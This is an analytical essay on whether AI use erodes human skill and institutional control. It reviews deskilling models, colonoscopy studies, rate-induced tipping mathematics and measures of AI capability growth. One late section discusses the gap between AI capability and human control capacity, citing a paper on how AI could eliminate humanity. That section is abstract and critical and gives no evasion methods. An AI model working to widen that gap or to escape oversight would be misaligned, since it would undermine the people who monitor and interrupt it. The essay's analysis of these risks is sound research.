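People who get answers from an AI system spend less time diagnosing problems, trying alternatives and correcting mistakes. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models what happens if people need this exploratory work to stay able to handle unfamiliar problems. Battu calls that ability adaptive capacity, but "skill" is a clearer word here because the ability is narrower than being able to manage a whole system's resilience.

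The model has three main variables, each between 0 and 1: skill (*z*), the intensity of AI assistance (*a*) and the amount of exploratory work people still do (*s*). Exploration starts at *s*₀ and falls as assistance rises, so *s* = *s*₀ − *αa*, where *α* is positive if AI replaces exploration. Skill then changes at the rate

*η* × *s* × *z*^*γ* × (1 − *z*) − *ρ* × (1 − *s*) × *z*

The first half is what people gain by exploring, and the second half is what they lose through routine work. *η* and *ρ* set the speed of each. The important term is the exponent *γ*, which Battu sets above 1, meaning that existing skill helps build more skill. An hour of practice therefore adds more in a team that still has mentors and good diagnostic routines than in one that has lost them.

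As an illustration, Battu uses *η* = 4, *ρ* = 1, *γ* = 2, *s*₀ = 0.85 and *α* = 0.6, which give the following results.

| AI assistance | Exploration | Level at which a skilled team settles | Threshold below which skill collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Above 0.58 | Below 0.50 | None | Every team collapses |

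A team with a skill of 0.2 would recover by itself if AI assistance were 0.25. If assistance were 0.5, the same team would be below the threshold for recovery and would lose its remaining skill. When assistance is above 0.58, the skilled state no longer exists, and even the best team's skill declines towards zero.

The model also has hysteresis. In Battu's simulation, AI assistance rises from zero to its maximum, stays there for a while and returns to zero. Skill falls and does not recover, because by the time the AI is gone, the team's skill is below the threshold for recovering without AI. Recovery would require retraining or protected practice as well as withdrawing the AI.

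With Battu's values, withdrawing assistance completely lets any team recover if it has kept more than about 5% of full skill, so only teams that have lost nearly all their skill stay trapped. Recovery is harder if the organisation only reduces assistance to a level of 0.5, because a team then needs a skill of at least 0.29. Battu did not calibrate the model to data, so these figures are not estimates for real workplaces.

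The hysteresis comes from setting *γ* above 1. If *γ* were below 1, practice would be relatively most effective at rebuilding a weak skill, and skill would recover smoothly once people were exploring again. For one person relearning something, a low *γ* seems at least as plausible, since people often relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. A high *γ* is more plausible for a profession that has lost its teachers.

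Battu also explains why managers might not notice the loss. A team with little skill can still do familiar work well, so the figures for that work don't show the decline. The team struggles when it has to abandon an old routine for a better one. Battu models this switch as escaping from a hollow by random exploration, with a chance roughly proportional to e^(−*b*/*z*), where *z* is the team's skill and *b* is larger for harder switches. Each halving of skill cuts the chance by a larger factor than the last. If *b* is 1, a fall in skill from 0.8 to 0.4 cuts the chance by a factor of about 3.5, and a further fall to 0.2 cuts it by a factor of 12.

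Even managers who noticed might go on using as much AI. A firm keeps all the extra output from AI, but other firms and the public share the benefit of having people who can diagnose unfamiliar problems. Battu shows that firms will therefore use more AI than is best for society, as long as AI replaces exploration.

### Delegation to a better machine

Battu's model has a variable for how much people use AI but none for how capable the AI is. Park, Kim and Han (2026) add one in *The enrichment paradox*. They named their result after a finding in ecology that a richer food supply for prey can destabilise both the prey and its predators.

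Their variables are human capability (*H*), the share of tasks that people delegate to AI (*D*) and the capability of the AI (*K*), all between 0 and 1. The first two change over time at these rates:

change in *H* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

change in *D* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *δD*²(1 − *D*)

(The Greek letters are separate from Battu's.) People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already know something. They forget in proportion to what they delegate. They delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and also when everyone else is delegating (the *δ* term). As people practice less, their capability falls, the AI's lead grows, and they delegate even more.

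As long as the AI's capability, *K*, is below 1, two outcomes are stable: people keep full capability and delegate nothing, or they delegate everything and can do nothing themselves. Better AI shrinks the range of starting points that lead to the first outcome. Leaving social pressure aside, people take work back only while they are better than the AI. If *K* is 0.5, anyone with a capability between 0.5 and 1 does so, but if *K* is 0.9, only those above 0.9 do. A person who stays at 0.8 is therefore inside the safe range when *K* is 0.5 and outside it when *K* reaches 0.9.

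These equations have no tipping point before *K* reaches 1. The paper's main threshold of about 0.85 comes from a simulation of 100 people over 200 steps. Average human capability stayed above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80. It ended at 0.594 when *K* was 0.85, at 0.162 when *K* was 0.90 and at 0.045 when *K* was 0.95. Park and colleagues attribute the collapse before *K* reaches 1 to random variation in the simulation, which pushes people over the boundary between the basins.

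The threshold probably also depends on people's starting capability. Every simulated person begins with a capability of about 0.8, so whenever *K* is above that, the AI is better than most people from the first step. A population that started at 0.95 might well tip later. The threshold is therefore not a safe limit for AI capability in general, and Park and colleagues call it a hypothesis. They estimate from exam-style benchmarks that GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023, though they regard such estimates as upper bounds.

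They also simulated having people do some tasks without AI. With *K* at 0.9 and 20% of tasks done this way, human capability ended at 0.305, 92% higher than the baseline result of 0.159. In the baseline, AI failed 5% of the time, which forced people to practise a little. With perfectly reliable AI, capability ended at 0.127. The 20% rule left people with less than a third of full capability and well under half of the 0.8 at which they started, although Park and colleagues claim that it preserves the majority of human capability. In their simulations, people had to do 40% of tasks without AI to finish above 0.5.

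A bigger problem is that their own equation contradicts their claim that the loss is irreversible. They estimate that people who had lost all capability would need about 2,000 units of time to get halfway back, even with no AI. But putting their stated values (*α* = 0.05, *ε* = 0.01) into the equation gives about 92, and elsewhere they report a recovery time of 77.8 for the same *ε*. So removing AI does restore capability in this model, though slowly. People stay dependent because the AI is still available and better than they are, so they keep handing tasks back to it. In Battu's model, by contrast, skill below the threshold stays lost even after the AI is removed.

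The model's fit to real data is weaker evidence than it seems. Park and colleagues chose the rate of forgetting in each of four fields to match a single measured decline, which is always possible with one free number. They also fitted the model to 102 national mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and it accounted for 94.6% of the variation. But they used the spread of the internet as a stand-in for delegation, and they accept that this cannot establish what caused scores to fall. They conclude that the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not yet the threshold.

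### Penalties that hold and then collapse

People can lose control of AI by losing the skill to oversee it or by losing the means to make firms keep that skill. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system can understand its limits and override it. A client cannot tell from a good report whether the firm still employs anyone who could have caught an error in it. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a firm shows that it still employs such people by promising in the contract to pay a large sum if its work fails.

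The payment has to be larger than the loss because clients cannot prove every failure. If they can prove only half, the payment must be twice the loss to cover clients' losses on average. Failures are even harder to prove if the firm checks one AI system with another built on the same model, since both will tend to make the same mistakes.

English courts will not enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. Bauer assumes that they would accept a firm's human backup as such an interest, but only where penalties are large enough to show that the backup exists. Expectations about rulings can therefore be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects courts to uphold large penalties, a firm's promise to pay one is evidence that it has backup, so firms keep people who can catch errors and courts have an interest to protect. If everyone expects courts to award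 only compensation, the promise is no longer evidence of backup, so firms stop paying for it and courts have no such interest to protect.

Let *m* be the penalty that people expect courts to enforce, as a multiple of the loss. The next expected multiple is

1 + *λ* × *F*(*m*)

where *F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which a multiple of *m* is large enough to work, and *λ* is the extra that courts will allow. Bauer sets *λ* at 3 for England, after a case in which the courts accepted a default interest rate four times the normal one. Suppose people expect a multiple of 2. That is enough in about 46% of cases, so the next expected multiple is 1 + 3 × 0.46, or about 2.4, and expectations keep rising until they reach 4. If people expect 1.5, that is enough in only about 1% of cases, so the next figure is about 1.03 and expectations sink to 1, which is plain compensation. The threshold between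 the two outcomes is 1.77.

In Bauer's calibration, the average multiple that cases require is now about 2.13. Bauer expects more capable AI to raise this average, because a growing share of the remaining errors will be ones that the checking system also makes. As the average rises, the threshold moves up towards the stable multiple of 4. The two meet when the average reaches 3.05, and large penalties are then no longer sustainable. Mathematicians call such a meeting point a *fold*. Another fold occurs at 1.66, below which plain compensation would stop being stable.

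When the average requirement is between 1.66 and 3.05, both outcomes are stable, and which one a country has depends on its history. If England starts with large penalties, they stay at four times the loss while the average requirement climbs from 2.13 to 3.05, then collapse to compensation. Somebody studying contracts would see a multiple of 4 both when the requirement was 2 and when it was 3, just before the collapse. Lowering the requirement to 2.5 afterwards would not restore the large penalties. It would have to fall below 1.66, which Bauer finds impossible because some failures would have to be provable with complete certainty.

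A temporary shock could have the same effect. In January 2026 insurers began to exclude generative AI from some liability cover, which limits what firms can credibly promise to pay. In one of Bauer's simulations, cutting that limit to 1.5 times the contract's value pushed expectations below the threshold within three periods, and they did not recover when the cover returned. Expectations did recover when the cover returned after a single period.

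All of this depends on the untested assumption that courts would recognise human backup as a legitimate interest. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, knows of no court that has ruled on the question, and accepts that a single ruling against this assumption in any country would refute the model there. The second stable outcome also depends on courts enforcing a recognised penalty at the maximum. Bauer shows that if they enforced it only at the multiple that people already expected, expectations would generally drift down to the level of compensation and there would be no threshold to cross.

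Several things could also prevent the collapse or limit its cost. A senior court could endorse large penalties and change expectations at once. Firms could rewrite the penalty as a price adjustment, which English courts do not review in the same way, so the collapse should cost no more than the redrafting. The AI Act's rules on keeping logs make failures easier to prove, which lowers the average requirement. Bauer's model is therefore more convincing as an example of how a legal safeguard could seem sound until it failed than as a forecast about English law.

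### Skill loss among doctors

Colonoscopy is a good field for studying skill loss because doctors record what they find. The usual measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that may become cancer). AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the procedure.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI. It compared the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for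 other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in the patients or the season could also have contributed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. According to The Hospitalist, the drop was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable, but detection rates that are unusually high for a few months by chance tend to fall afterwards anyway.

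The study also fits the two skill models less well than it first seems to. Once the centres had AI, they randomly assigned patients to procedures with or without it, so the doctors never stopped practising unaided. They did 648 unaided procedures in the later period, only 18% fewer than before. If the counts reflect their workload, so small a loss of practice seems unlikely to have lowered their detection rate by a fifth in three months. It seems more likely that the doctors got used to waiting for the AI to mark something and searched less carefully when it was off. That would still harm patients, but a habit should be easier to reverse than the loss of a skill.

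A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp 5 mm or larger.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
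|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Between the first phase and the last, their odds of finding a polyp were almost unchanged (an odds ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no change). For the experienced doctors, the ratio was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Both ratios are adjusted for differences among doctors but not among patients. The Polish study's figure of 0.69 is below the experienced doctors' interval, but the two studies measured different things and their margins of error overlap.

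The Norwegian trial deserves somewhat more weight on this question because it was planned in advance and actually took the AI away. But every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and three of the inexperienced ones did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Many doctors did only about 100 procedures with AI, which may be too few to cause lasting harm. Neither study lasted long enough to look for a collapse, and the Norwegian doctors had no measurable loss to recover from, so hysteresis in human skill is still a theoretical possibility.

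There is less evidence on longer exposure. Park and colleagues cite a simulator study in which 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness after years of flying with autopilot. They treat this as a 38% loss of capability, which is correct only if nearly all the pilots would have passed before. The pilots' manual control held up well, but the thinking they had left to the automation got worse. This suggests that people lose the specific skills they stop using.

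### When AI makes people more capable

There is also good evidence that AI improves doctors' performance, at least while it is switched on. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* describes a Danish trial of 795 patients in which doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of procedures with AI and 46.6% without. The gain was clear among experts but not among less experienced doctors, the reverse of the Norwegian pattern, even though both trials used the same product. It is therefore still uncertain which doctors benefit most.

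Gains like these can hide a loss of unaided ability. Suppose a clinic used AI for half its patients, and its detection rate rose by 12.5 percentage points for them, as in Denmark, but fell by 6 points for the others, as in Poland. Its average detection rate would rise by about 3 points while its doctors became less able to work without AI. Patients would be better off on average as long as the AI kept working.

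AI can also teach, which challenges the skill models more directly. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had used AI in their initial training did better in their later colonoscopies. The study covered only six doctors and used existing records, so the result is suggestive at best. Park and colleagues cite a larger effect among students, who scored 17% lower on unaided exams after practising with unrestricted GPT-4. Students who practised with a version that gave hints instead of answers showed no such decline. This suggests that the design of the tool mattered a great deal. Park and colleagues read it as a sign that partial practice lets people recover, but the students who got hints had no decline to recover from.

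In Battu's model, *α* is negative if AI prompts people to explore more, and every conclusion about AI's effect on skill then reverses. With *α* at −0.2 and AI assistance at 0.5, exploration rises from 0.85 to 0.95 and the threshold for collapse falls from 0.05 to about 0.01. Battu suggests tools that ask for the user's own diagnosis first, or that offer competing hypotheses for the user to judge. The same tool may help an expert search more widely but do a beginner's thinking for them.

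People might also use the time that AI saves to get better at something else. Park and colleagues tested this in a two-skill version of their model. When people put all the time saved on one skill into the other, their overall capability rose slightly above the baseline. The benefit lasted only while AI was good at one skill and poor at the other. Once AI was good at both, both human skills collapsed. Because the two skills are fixed, the model leaves out the possibility that AI creates new kinds of work for people to become good at.

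Institutions can gain capacity in similar ways. An AI tool that trained new caseworkers quickly would widen the benefits agency's basin, just as simpler procedures would. A regulator could use AI to look for errors that its own staff would miss. This helps more if the checking system makes different mistakes from the system it checks. Bauer cites Kim and colleagues, who compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of tasks, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A regulator would therefore do better to check a model with one from a different family. It may soon be able to verify that two models come from different families. Bauer also cites Wu and colleagues, who sorted 58 models into families with 94% accuracy without seeing their training data.

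## Can a change be too fast for a system that would survive it slowly?

In Bauer's model, large penalties collapse once the average requirement passes 3.05, whether that takes two years or twenty. Battu's skilled teams also lose their stable state at a fixed level of AI assistance. Other systems could survive the same change in conditions if it happened slowly, but collapse because it happens too fast.

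Forests may be an example. Vasconcelos, Marquitti and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems*, suggest that if droughts had intensified over centuries, drought-resistant trees could have replaced the others. In recent decades droughts have intensified so quickly that the existing trees die before resistant species can spread. But they add that nobody has explicitly tested forests for this kind of collapse.

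### Noise, level and speed

Vasconcelos and colleagues distinguish three ways a system can leave a stable regime. In *noise-induced tipping*, random disturbances push it over the threshold while conditions stay the same. In *bifurcation-induced tipping*, conditions reach a critical level at which the stable state disappears. In *rate-induced tipping*, the system leaves the regime because conditions change too fast, though it would have survived the same change made slowly.

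Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, explain the third kind with the ball and the hilly surface. The whole surface slides sideways and keeps its shape. If it slides slowly, the ball rolls along with its hollow. If it slides quickly, the ridge passes under the ball before the ball has moved far, and the ball rolls down the other side even though its hollow still exists.

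This gives a simple test. If the ball's resting place before the change lies outside the new basin after it, a fast enough change will tip the system. The test does not give the critical rate, which also depends on how quickly the ball rolls.

Ritchie and colleagues' example from human affairs is the English power grid on the night of the 1990 World Cup semi-final. The operators had prepared for high demand after the match, but not for extra time and penalties. When the match ended, the speed of the rise in demand, rather than its peak, left them too little time to react. The country narrowly avoided a blackout, so the example shows the danger of tipping rather than tipping itself.

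Real cases usually mix the three kinds of tipping. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) notes that noise can make a system tip at a slower rate of change. Random shocks that repeatedly push a system towards its threshold leave it less room to fall behind changing conditions.

### The standard example

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, work through an example with one equation. The state of the system is *x*, the conditions around it are *s*, and *x* changes over time at the rate

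d*x*/d*t* = (*x* + *s*)² − *m*

where *m* is a positive number. Suppose that *m* is 1 and *s* stays at 0. The system then has a stable state at −1 and a threshold at 1. From anywhere below 1 it returns to −1, and from anywhere above 1 it runs away. If *s* is 5 instead, the stable state is at −6 and the threshold at −4. The two are still 2 apart, and no value of *s* ever removes the stable state. But a system resting at −1 would be on the wrong side of the threshold if *s* jumped from 0 to 5 at once.

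Now let *s* rise steadily at a rate *r*. It helps to measure the system's position relative to the moving landscape, by writing *y* = *x* + *s*. Since *s* adds *r* to the movement of *y*, the equation becomes

d*y*/d*t* = *y*² − *m* + *r*

The right-hand side is zero at *y* = −√(*m* − *r*), which is the stable state, and at *y* = √(*m* − *r*), which is the threshold. Both exist only while *r* is below *m*. The margin between them is 2√(*m* − *r*), which gives these values when *m* is 1:

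| Rate of change, *r* | Stable state | Threshold | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.32 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 1 | None | None | None |

As the rate of change rises toward the critical rate, the margin shrinks slowly at first and then very fast. At half the critical rate, the system has lost only 29% of its original margin, but it loses almost a third over the last tenth of the increase.

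The critical rate equals *m* because *m* is the system's top speed as it moves from the threshold back toward the stable state, reached halfway between the two. If the landscape moves faster than that, the system falls behind wherever it starts. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) similarly describes rate-induced tipping as a competition between restoration and drift.

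Increasing *m* widens the basin and raises the critical rate. Raising *m* from 1 to 4 doubles the width of the basin at rest, from 2 to 4, and quadruples the critical rate.

Width and speed of return don't have to go together, and Ashwin and colleagues separate them in a simpler model. There, the pull towards the stable state is proportional to the system's distance from it. When the stable state drifts steadily, the system trails behind by the speed of the drift divided by the speed of return. It tips if this lag exceeds its distance to the threshold, so

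critical rate = speed of return × distance to the threshold

Multiplying an institution's speed of return by the lag it can tolerate gives the fastest drift it can survive. If the speed is 0.5 a year and the tolerable lag is 2 units, that limit is 1 unit a year. Speed of return is engineering resilience, while tolerable lag belongs to ecological resilience, and the two matter equally when conditions keep moving. However, the formula overestimates the limit because the pull back toward equilibrium has to weaken near a threshold. For the standard example, it gives a critical rate four times too high.

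### A race between two rates

The equation can also illustrate a race between AI and the institutions that control it. Let *r* be how fast AI changes the conditions institutions face, and *m* their ability to keep up. Nobody has measured either in these units, so the numbers below are an illustration, not a forecast.

Suppose *r* starts at 0.25 and doubles every 4 months, while *m* starts at 1 and grows by 0.5 a year. After *t* years, *r* is 0.25 × 8^*t* and *m* is 1 + 0.5*t*. The institutions begin with four times the capacity they need, but *r* overtakes *m* after about ten months. Other assumptions give very different answers.

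| Growth of *r*, from 0.25 | Growth of *m*, from 1 | When *r* overtakes *m* |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 4 months | 0.5 a year | 0.83 years |
| Doubles every 4 months | 1.5 a year | 1.15 years |
| Doubles every 8 months | 0.5 a year | 2 years |
| Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every 6 months | 2 years |
| Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every 4 months | Never |
| Doubles every 4 months, then stops at 1.4 | 0.5 a year | Never |
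| Stays at 0.25 | None | Never |

Tripling the growth of *m* delays the point at which *r* overtakes it by less than four months, whereas lengthening the doubling time of *r* to 8 months delays it by fourteen. With linear growth, *m* would have to increase by 7.5 a year, fifteen times the original figure, to stay ahead of *r* for two years. These results favour slowing AI over improving institutions because they assume that *r* compounds while *m* grows by a fixed amount each year. If *m* compounds as fast as *r*, the institutions keep their fourfold lead forever.

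The last row of the table requires no improvement in institutions. Suppose that AI capability doubles every 4 months. If institutions have to adjust to the absolute gain, each doubling requires twice as much adjustment as the one before, and *r* doubles too. But if every doubling requires about the same amount of adjustment, *r* is constant. A steady exponential trend in capability is compatible with both the first row and the last. The trend alone can't show which one applies, because that depends on how AI affects institutions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) is cautious on this point, saying that institutions "might lag behind" a self-sustaining acceleration in AI.

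### After the crossing

When *r* rises above *m*, the stable state disappears, but the system does not collapse at once. It still has to travel from where that state was to the far side of the basin, and at first it moves slowly. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) describes a gradual increase in the rate as a slow passage through the critical point.

In the first row of the table, a system that starts in its stable state has barely moved relative to the landscape when *r* overtakes *m*. Solving the equation step by step shows that it reaches the point of no recovery some ten months later, about 1.66 years after the start. If conditions stopped changing before then, it would return to its stable state. Hastings and colleagues make the same point about coral reefs, which can still recover after they have in effect tipped if people act quickly, because the collapse is slow.

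The delay leaves time to respond, but the necessary cut in *r* grows as that time runs out. Just after the crossing, bringing *r* back to slightly below *m* would be enough. After 1.6 years, *r* would have to fall at once from about 7 to below 1.

Reversing a change quickly can be dangerous in some systems. In the standard example, reversal is safe because it moves the threshold away from the system. But Ritchie and colleagues give a model with a differently shaped landscape, in which people trying to avoid a critical level reverse conditions so fast that the system tips on the way back. In their model of a power grid, however, a slow reversal ended in a blackout, a medium one in a temporary drop in voltage, and a fast one in no noticeable disruption. Suddenly withdrawing AI from a hospital that depends on it is also a fast change in conditions, so it could do harm even if a gradual withdrawal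 would not.

Models also differ in whether the damage is permanent. *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* (2026) has two populations that keep pace with their environment when it changes at a rate of 0.01. At 0.03 both go extinct, whereas in an earlier model of this kind the collapse was temporary.

### Systems that depend on one another

In the standard example, *m* is fixed unless somebody changes it by hand. Vasconcelos and colleagues make adaptation part of the model. Each system keeps shifting its ideal conditions towards the actual conditions, at a speed of *α* times the gap between the two. If actual conditions move at a steady rate *r*, the gap settles at *r*/*α*. The system has a stable state only while the gap is below 1, so *r* has to stay below *α*.

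Here *α* is the closest thing to adaptive capacity in any of these equations. Total change matters as well as speed, because the gap can never exceed the total change. If conditions move by less than 1 in total, a healthy system survives at any speed.

The network version links many such systems, and each gets its adaptive capacity from its neighbours. A neighbour contributes less as it weakens and nothing once it collapses. In simulations, the systems with few connections tipped first, and the well-connected ones followed because they had relied on neighbours that had already collapsed.

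Suppose that systems have four connections on average and that *α* is 1 for an average system with healthy neighbours. A system with two connections then has an *α* of 0.5, and one with eight has an *α* of 2. If conditions change at a rate of 0.7, the system with two connections cannot keep up, but the one with eight can. However, if six of those eight neighbours are poorly connected and collapse, the system's *α* falls to 0.5 at most, and it collapses too.

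Vasconcelos and colleagues ran 30 networks of 1,000 systems each, in which a few hubs had very many connections. Above a critical rate of change, every system in every network collapsed. In a narrow range just below that rate, only some networks survived. The order of collapse was the same in networks with other structures.

The model makes adaptive capacity proportional to the number of connections, so it is not surprising that poorly connected systems failed first. The more informative result is that the hubs also failed and did not keep other systems from failing. If regulators work in the same way, a large national agency that borrows expertise from many small ones could look secure until the small ones had lost their own experts. Watching the weakest agencies would then give earlier warning than watching the strongest.

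But Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that better-connected systems might in some circumstances tip sooner, if connections spread trouble as well as help. Hastings and colleagues cite the Arab Spring, when protests in some countries set off protests in others but skipped some countries in between. A shared AI supplier would also be a connection that spreads trouble.

### Is any speed safe?

Panahi, Do and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* that slowing a harmful change may prevent collapse only when the rate is practically zero. The standard example is much more hopeful, since it suggests that a society can avoid collapse by keeping the rate of change below a critical value.

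They simulated ten networks of plants and pollinators, each with 22 to 95 species, based on field data from places as far apart as Greenland and New Zealand. For each network they drew 100,000 random starting points from which the community would survive if conditions stayed the same. Then they raised the pollinators' death rate at a steady rate *r* from a lower value to a higher one, held it there, and counted how many of the starting points now led to extinction.

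In all ten networks, the share that tipped rose steeply as soon as *r* was visibly above zero and then levelled off. It fitted the formula

chance of tipping = *B* × e^(−*C* × *D*/*r*)

where *D* is the total change in the death rate, and *B* and *C* are constants fitted to each network. For a network in the United States with 7 plants and 33 pollinators, *B* is 0.55, *C* is 0.19 and *D* is 0.17. The formula then gives these results:

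| Rate of change, *r* | Time the change takes | Chance of tipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 40% |
| 0.01 | 17 | 2% |
| 0.001 | 170 | Practically none |

The result disagrees with the standard example mainly because the systems start in different places. Ashwin and colleagues' critical rate of *m* applies to a system that starts at its stable state or no more than halfway from there to the threshold. Panahi and colleagues include starting points right beside the threshold, where the slightest movement of the boundary can leave a system on the wrong side. The standard example gives the same result if it starts there. With *m* at 1, the critical rate is 0.75 for a system that starts at *y* = 0.5 and only 0.19 for one that starts at 0.9. The critical rate approaches zero as the starting point approaches the threshold.

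Panahi and colleagues derive their formula from a model with only two variables, the average plant and the average pollinator, so the number of species does not make the difference. But they argue that complicated ecosystems are especially likely to be far from equilibrium, which would make starting points near the threshold more relevant. This is reasonable for places with frequent droughts and storms, though few communities are likely to spend equal time in every part of their basin.

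"Practically zero" also sounds more hopeless than it is. Panahi and colleagues' formula for the chance of tipping is almost flat just above a rate of zero, although they say that the chance grows fastest there. For the American network, the formula is steepest at a rate of about 0.016. *D*/*r* is the time the change takes, so the chance of tipping halves with every 3.6 extra units of time. A sparse plant population in the model doubles in about 2.3 units. At a rate of 0.01, the change takes about as long as seven doublings, so that rate is slow but not practically zero.

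The benefit of slowing down therefore depends on how fast the change already is. In the American network, halving the rate from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of tipping only from 53% to 52%, while halving it from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the chance from 11% to 2%. If AI is changing conditions much faster than institutions can respond, a modest slowdown might be nearly useless even though a large one would work.

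A system that starts at its stable state will survive a change that is slow enough, provided that state persists throughout. *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension* (2015) proves this for a broad class of models. It also shows that a system can survive a change made slowly, tip when it is made faster and survive again when it is made faster still, so there is not always a single critical rate. Wang, Zheng and Altmann (2026), in *Fractals in rate-induced tipping*, find models in which safe and unsafe rates are mixed together at every scale, although they say that most known examples have one critical rate. A government that has seen one fast change end well therefore cannot safely conclude that slower ones would too.

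The standard example and the pollinator networks do not show whether human control over AI has a critical rate. Both assume a threshold beyond which the system collapses, and researchers have not established that human control has one. Both also leave out people who see a change coming, such as a regulator who can hire staff before a new AI system arrives. Vasconcelos and colleagues apply the idea to AI and write that its development outpaces governance "by many orders of magnitude", but they give no measurements of the speed of either.

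In all these models, the rate of change is also set outside the system, as it is for a reef in a warming sea. AI developers and governments partly decide how fast AI changes, and they could choose to slow it, as the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked in 2023. But competition and dependence on AI could also make them speed up as their control weakens. The rate would then rise just as the capacity to keep up fell, and a margin calculated for a fixed rate would be an overestimate.

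## How fast are AI capabilities moving, and how fast are institutions?

Nobody has a common unit for comparing the speed of AI progress with the speed of the institutions that control it. Researchers measure AI by the length of the tasks it can finish or by its test scores. For legislation, almost the only measure available is the time between a proposal and an enforceable rule.

### The capability–control gap

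Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the problem as a subtraction:

gap = AI capability − control capacity

Capability here means the things AI systems can do that have serious consequences. Control capacity is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems. If capability grows faster than control capacity, the gap between them widens.

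This follows only if both quantities are measured in the same unit, and that unit stays fixed throughout the comparison. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no such common scale, and they warn that rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 would not create one. Someone would first have to work out how much each capability requires of each safeguard.

Whether institutions are keeping up with AI can depend on how progress is measured. According to figures in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, in December 2024 OpenAI's o1 could do tasks that take a programmer 40 minutes. GPT-5 could do three-hour tasks in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks in February 2026. Progress was five times as fast in the second period as in the first when measured in hours, but only about a fifth faster when measured in doublings. A regulator whose capacity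 grew at a steady pace would have fallen far behind by the first measure and roughly kept up by the second.

Even if the gap were definitely widening, control might still be adequate, because the safeguards might have started with a large margin. A constant gap might also have been dangerous all along. A single total could hide a missing safeguard.

Sienicki and Sienicki take seriously the objection that institutions will adapt to AI, as they did to aviation, nuclear energy and medicine. They reply that these cases show adaptation is possible but not that it will come in time, since institutions can improve and still fall behind. The reply is fair, but without a common scale for comparing the speed of AI with that of institutions, it is just as hard to show that institutions are falling behind as that they are keeping up.

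Their idea of *control lag* is easier to use. It compares the usual interval between important changes to AI systems in use with the time institutions need to assess and respond to a change. Both are lengths of time, so we can at least compare them. A long response time does not necessarily mean there is danger, because existing restrictions may cover the change, or a developer may hold a system back until the response is ready.

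### How fast AI capabilities are growing

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in time taken by a human expert, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks that are mostly in software. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended. It also averages over very uneven abilities. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

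The longest time-horizon estimates are the least certain. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of almost four doublings, or more than a year of progress at recent rates. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had few tasks left that could establish the upper limit of its ability. METR later warned that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

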